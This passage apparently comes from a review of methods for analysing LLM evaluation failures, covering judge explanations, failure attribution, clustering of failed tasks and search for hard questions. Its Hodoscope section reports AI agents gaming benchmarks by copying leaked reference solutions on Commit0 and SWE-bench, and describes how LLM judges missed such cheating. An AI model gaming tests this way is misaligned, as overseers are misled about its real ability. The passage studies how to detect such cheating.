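The categories were fairly stable. When the researchers used a larger sample and a reworded prompt, 88% of the original categories reappeared. With a smaller sample and a different model, only 52% did, though these included most of the common ones. *GRACE* (2026) similarly reports that two judge models used the same categories for errors in reasoning about a given text, but assigned different shares of the errors to them. The list of categories in such a study is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

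### Is the judge's explanation the cause?

Many wrong answers contain several errors, so if a judge must choose one category for each answer, the statistics can vary greatly with how it chooses. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) demonstrated this with school maths problems in eleven languages. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for several kinds of failure in the answers of twelve models. One kind, which Beesetty named "compositional collapse", occurs when a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it.

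Half of the failed answers showed evidence of more than one kind of failure. A program then tested for each kind in a fixed order and assigned the first that matched. Depending on the order, compositional collapse accounted for 26% to 76% of the failures. Swapping the order of two tests changed the most common failure for eleven of the twelve models. ErrorMap doesn't use a fixed order, but its judge also has to choose a single error for each answer.

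Beesetty then asked native speakers to assess 179 of the answers. They almost always agreed with Claude about whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but agreed little better than chance about whether a wrong answer showed compositional collapse (kappa 0.09). A second group of native speakers agreed with the first fairly well about compositional collapse when both gave a definite answer (kappa 0.66), so the category wasn't hopelessly vague. The main problem was the prompt, since Claude's kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 when it received the same instructions as the people. Researchers should therefore check a judge's explanations separately, even if it is excellent at marking answers.

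Some of the failures came from flawed test problems rather than the models' reasoning. The Bengali and Chinese translations of one problem omitted an important clause, so the reference answer no longer matched the question. Claude attributed these failures to the models' reasoning. In the round of testing that contained this problem, it reported compositional collapse about four times as often as the native speakers did, compared with 1.2 times as often elsewhere.

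Even an explanation that everyone accepts may not identify the cause. If a judge attributes a failure to a wrong multiplication, a researcher can correct that step and let the model continue. If the final answer is still wrong, the multiplication can't be the whole explanation. ErrorMap doesn't include such a test. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding errors in the work of AI agents, has the judge assess whether correcting a step would have led to success. This is the right question, but the judge's answer is untested. *CARE* (2026) uses a more convincing procedure for customer-service agents. Where possible, it reruns a failed case while changing only the model, the instructions or the tools, and it labels the cause "unknown" if none of these reruns can isolate it.

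Judges also often fail to locate errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested three judges on 311 runs, each with 30 steps and one planted error. GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 5 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of the runs, much better than the 3% expected from guessing. On 55 other agent failures, with no planted error, GPT-4.1 was right 55% of the time.

A high score on such a test can also be misleading. A simple program that looked at the words in each step, without comparing steps, found all 311 planted errors, so the planted steps evidently had recognisable wording. Xu and Gao also trained small models on the correct labels, which scored almost 100%. Adding harmless text after the errors then lowered the models' accuracy by 31 to 99 percentage points, because they had learned a side effect of how the benchmark's makers planted the errors.

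### Which models fail the same tasks?

Grouping tasks by who fails them avoids the need for explanations. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, starts with a table of tasks and models. In this invented example, 1 means that a model passed and 0 that it failed:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a restaurant bill | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Work out when a train arrives | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
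| Write exactly 50 words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Name the author of a novel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Name a country's capital | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The distance between two tasks can be measured as the number of models whose results differ between them. It is 0 between the bill and the train, 1 between either of these and the 50 words, and 3 or 4 between any of these three and either factual question. The tasks therefore form two clusters. Writing 50 words is in the same cluster as the arithmetic tasks although it isn't obviously arithmetic, perhaps because all three involve numbers.

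The silhouette score measures how well an item fits its cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the item's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to those of the nearest other cluster. For the 50 words, a is 1 and b is 3, so s is 2/3, or 0.67. The average for all five tasks is 0.88. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and well separated, 0 means items lie on the border between clusters, and a negative score means items are closer to another cluster than to their own.

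The table shows that models A and B fail the same tasks, but not why. Both may be bad with numbers, or one company may have trained both on the same data. If they share training data, the cluster reflects the company's training more than the tasks.

### 25 clusters of difficult tasks

Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, along with the results of 18 models, and analysed the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed. The analysis represented each task by its pass/fail results and, with a small weight, an embedding of its text. It then grouped the tasks with HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters, and split the results further, for a total of 25 clusters. GPT-5.4 read five typical tasks from each cluster and gave it a name.

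According to Saban, 86.7% of the clusters contain tasks from more than one benchmark. This percentage is not possible with 25 clusters, but it matches 13 out of 15, so it may come from an earlier version with 15 clusters.

The clusters are meant to help find a new model's weaknesses using fewer tasks. To test this, Saban left out one model at a time and built the clusters from the other 17. Saban then used the left-out model's results on a small number of tasks to estimate which clusters it was worst at. The table shows Kendall's τ between this estimated ranking and the ranking from the model's full results.

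| How the tasks were chosen | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 250 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Spread across benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Most uncertain results | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Spread across clusters | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

With 50 tasks, choosing by cluster gave 0.81, compared with 0.34 for choosing at random. Spreading the tasks across the six benchmarks gave 0.64, which is a fairer comparison because it needs no clusters. With 100 or more tasks, at least one other method did better than choosing by cluster, so the advantage is limited to small budgets. The estimates there are also uncertain, with a 95% margin of error of 0.13 on the 0.81.

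The test also favours FailureScope because it measures how well each method ranks FailureScope's own clusters. A method that guarantees some tasks from each cluster will naturally do well at this. A more neutral test would check whether 50 tasks reveal weaknesses that matter to a user, such as trouble with invoices.

### Problems with the pass/fail data

The pass/fail data had 55.2% of its results missing, partly because 12 of the 18 models had no results on three of the benchmarks. Saban replaced each missing result with the model's average pass rate, so a model that passed 40% of the tasks it attempted received 0.4 on every other task. Two programming tasks can therefore look alike because the same 12 models never attempted them, whether or not those models would have failed both.

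The silhouette scores don't support the chosen settings either. Saban reports choosing the weight of the text embedding by silhouette, but the chosen weight scored 0.119, lower than leaving the embedding out (0.21) or giving it more weight (0.28). Saban also writes that filling in missing results with averages substantially improved the clusters. In the published comparison, leaving those results missing scored 0.562, and filling them with zeros scored 0.774.

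Those higher scores don't prove that the other settings were better. Filling in zeros makes tasks with the same missing models nearly identical, which can create tight clusters out of missing data. The setting that scored 0.28 also left 24% of the tasks unclustered, compared with 3% for the chosen one. Still, the silhouette score isn't reliable evidence for these clusters.

Saban shows that the score is higher than in 1,000 copies of the data with each model's results shuffled among the tasks. But the shuffled copies kept the clusters from the original data. Clusters nearly always fit the data that produced them better than shuffled data, so clustering each shuffled copy afresh would have been more convincing.

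A more serious problem is that many of the recorded failures may not be failures. According to the published counts, all four recent models failed 356 of the 500 tasks from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 453 of the 500 from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. Good models do well on these old benchmarks. In one cluster about business, the recent models failed 93% to 100% of the tasks, while the much older Llama 3 70B failed 7%. The Llama results came from a public leaderboard, and the recent models' results came from Saban's own tests. A scoring fault is a more likely explanation than a collapse in the ability of four models from two companies.

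If so, it affects much of the analysis, because these 809 tasks are almost two thirds of the 1,253. The clusters may partly show which tasks the scoring program marked wrongly. A judge that read the answers could have found such errors quickly, so pass/fail clustering and judges' explanations are more useful together than alone.

The cluster names also need checking. Another OpenAI model reviewed the 15 clusters of the earlier version and rated only 55% of the sampled tasks as matching their cluster's name.

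### Longer conversations

Saban applied the same approach to 363 conversational tasks and five models. The tasks tested skills such as following several instructions at once, at depths from 0 to 6. This time there were no missing models or text embeddings. HDBSCAN found six clusters with a silhouette score of 0.92 and left about 26% of the tasks unclustered.

The largest cluster contained 162 tasks, mostly at depth 6, that all five models failed. This suggests that long conversations were hard for these models whatever skill they tested. The longest tasks may also have been unreasonably strict, but pass/fail results can't show whether they were.

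The high silhouette score is less impressive than it looks because five models can produce only 32 combinations of pass and fail. Many tasks therefore have identical results, which automatically form tight clusters.

The models performed differently on some smaller clusters of tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2 passed a group of ten tasks that the GPT and Claude models mostly failed, which Saban reasonably treats as a hypothesis to test on more tasks. In another group of 11, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 70% of the time and the other models at least 85% of the time. The published confidence intervals overlap, at 40% to 91.5% for Sonnet and 74.1% to 100% for a model that failed all 11, but Saban says they don't and therefore considers the difference real. Only GPT-5.4 failed another group of 21 tasks, and Saban suspects a fault in the test setup.

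### Passing without doing the task

A passing score can also hide a failure, if the model found a way to pass without doing the work. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that helps people notice such cases. It compares the actions of AI agents, such as opening a file or running a program, between two or more groups. The groups can be different models on one benchmark or one model on different tasks.

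A language model first summarises what each action does and why, leaving out names that are specific to a project. The tool turns the summaries into embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map, so that similar actions lie close together. For each group g and point p on the map, it then calculates

Δ(p) = density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p

Group g does something unusually often in areas where Δ is high. The tool highlights these areas, and a person reads a few of the actions to decide whether they are a problem. The tool can also suggest a reading order that favours distinctive actions and avoids ones close to those already listed.

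Researchers used Hodoscope to compare 15 models on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents have to write missing code. One cluster of actions stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers read these actions and found that the model was copying the original solutions, which the benchmark's makers had accidentally left accessible. After the makers fixed this, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models' scores fell by between 12 and 13 points.

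All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had only 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 would then have gone from eight passes to three, and each of the others would have lost two. A loss of two could be partly due to chance. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is stronger because the researchers saw it copying and it took almost four times as long after the repair.

### How much reading does it save?

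Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a clear case of cheating. ImpossibleBench consists of tasks that no agent can pass honestly. The SWE-bench runs had a flaw similar to the one in Commit0.

| Test | Share of actions that were clear cheating | Random order | Hodoscope's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 6 | 1 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 29 | 3 |
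| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91 | 4 |

This reduces the reviewer's work 6- to 23-fold, and it is most useful when cheating is rare. On Commit0, a reviewer reading at random would have found an example almost as easily. The figures assume that the reviewer recognises cheating on seeing it. Hodoscope also needs a suitable comparison group, because no area of the map will stand out if all the models cheat equally often. A single incident may be too rare to form a cluster.

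An LLM judge could read every action, but it may not know what to look for. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action from the SWE-bench runs in which an agent looked up an existing solution. Claude called this "a routine investigation step". After they explained how agents had exploited the flaw, Claude recognised the problem. This was a single example, though.

Giving judges examples of cheating doesn't always help. Adding six examples from Hodoscope to a prompt that already described cheating in general raised GPT-4o-mini's AUC, the chance that it scores a cheating run above an honest one, from 0.62 to 0.68, but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.97 to 0.93. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58% of the cheating, down from 86%. The examples may have led it to look too narrowly for the same tricks.

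### Searching for failures

Instead of analysing failures that have already happened, a program can choose questions that a model is likely to get wrong. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use earlier results to predict how likely a model is to fail each question. The prediction for a question x has an average μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). ProEval considers questions for which

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ

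and picks the one with the greatest uncertainty. For example, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, a question with a predicted failure rate of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.2 would qualify, because 0.4 + 0.2 is more than 0.5. This steers the search towards likely failures without testing the same weakness again and again. ProEval can also show the most promising questions to a language model and ask it to write harder ones, if necessary on a different topic.

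Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 28% to 30% of the existing maths questions that ProEval chose, compared with 7% of randomly chosen ones. It failed 21% to 31% of new maths questions written with ProEval's guidance, compared with 7% of those written without guidance. The results were less consistent for new yes-or-no questions that required background knowledge. The model failed 26% to 40% of those written with ProEval's guidance, depending on the version of ProEval, and 30% of those written without guidance.

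Some apparent failures may be mistakes in the answer key, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote along with the questions. The researchers solved 80 of the questions themselves and found that 90% of the key's answers were correct. On five of the eight questions the key got wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same mistake and was wrongly given a pass. On another, it answered correctly and was wrongly given a fail. In this small sample, errors in the key therefore caused more wrong passes than wrong fails.

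A failure rate from such a search is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the program is designed to pick hard questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, doesn't fail 30% of school maths problems overall. The search is useful for collecting failures that a person or an LLM judge can then try to explain.
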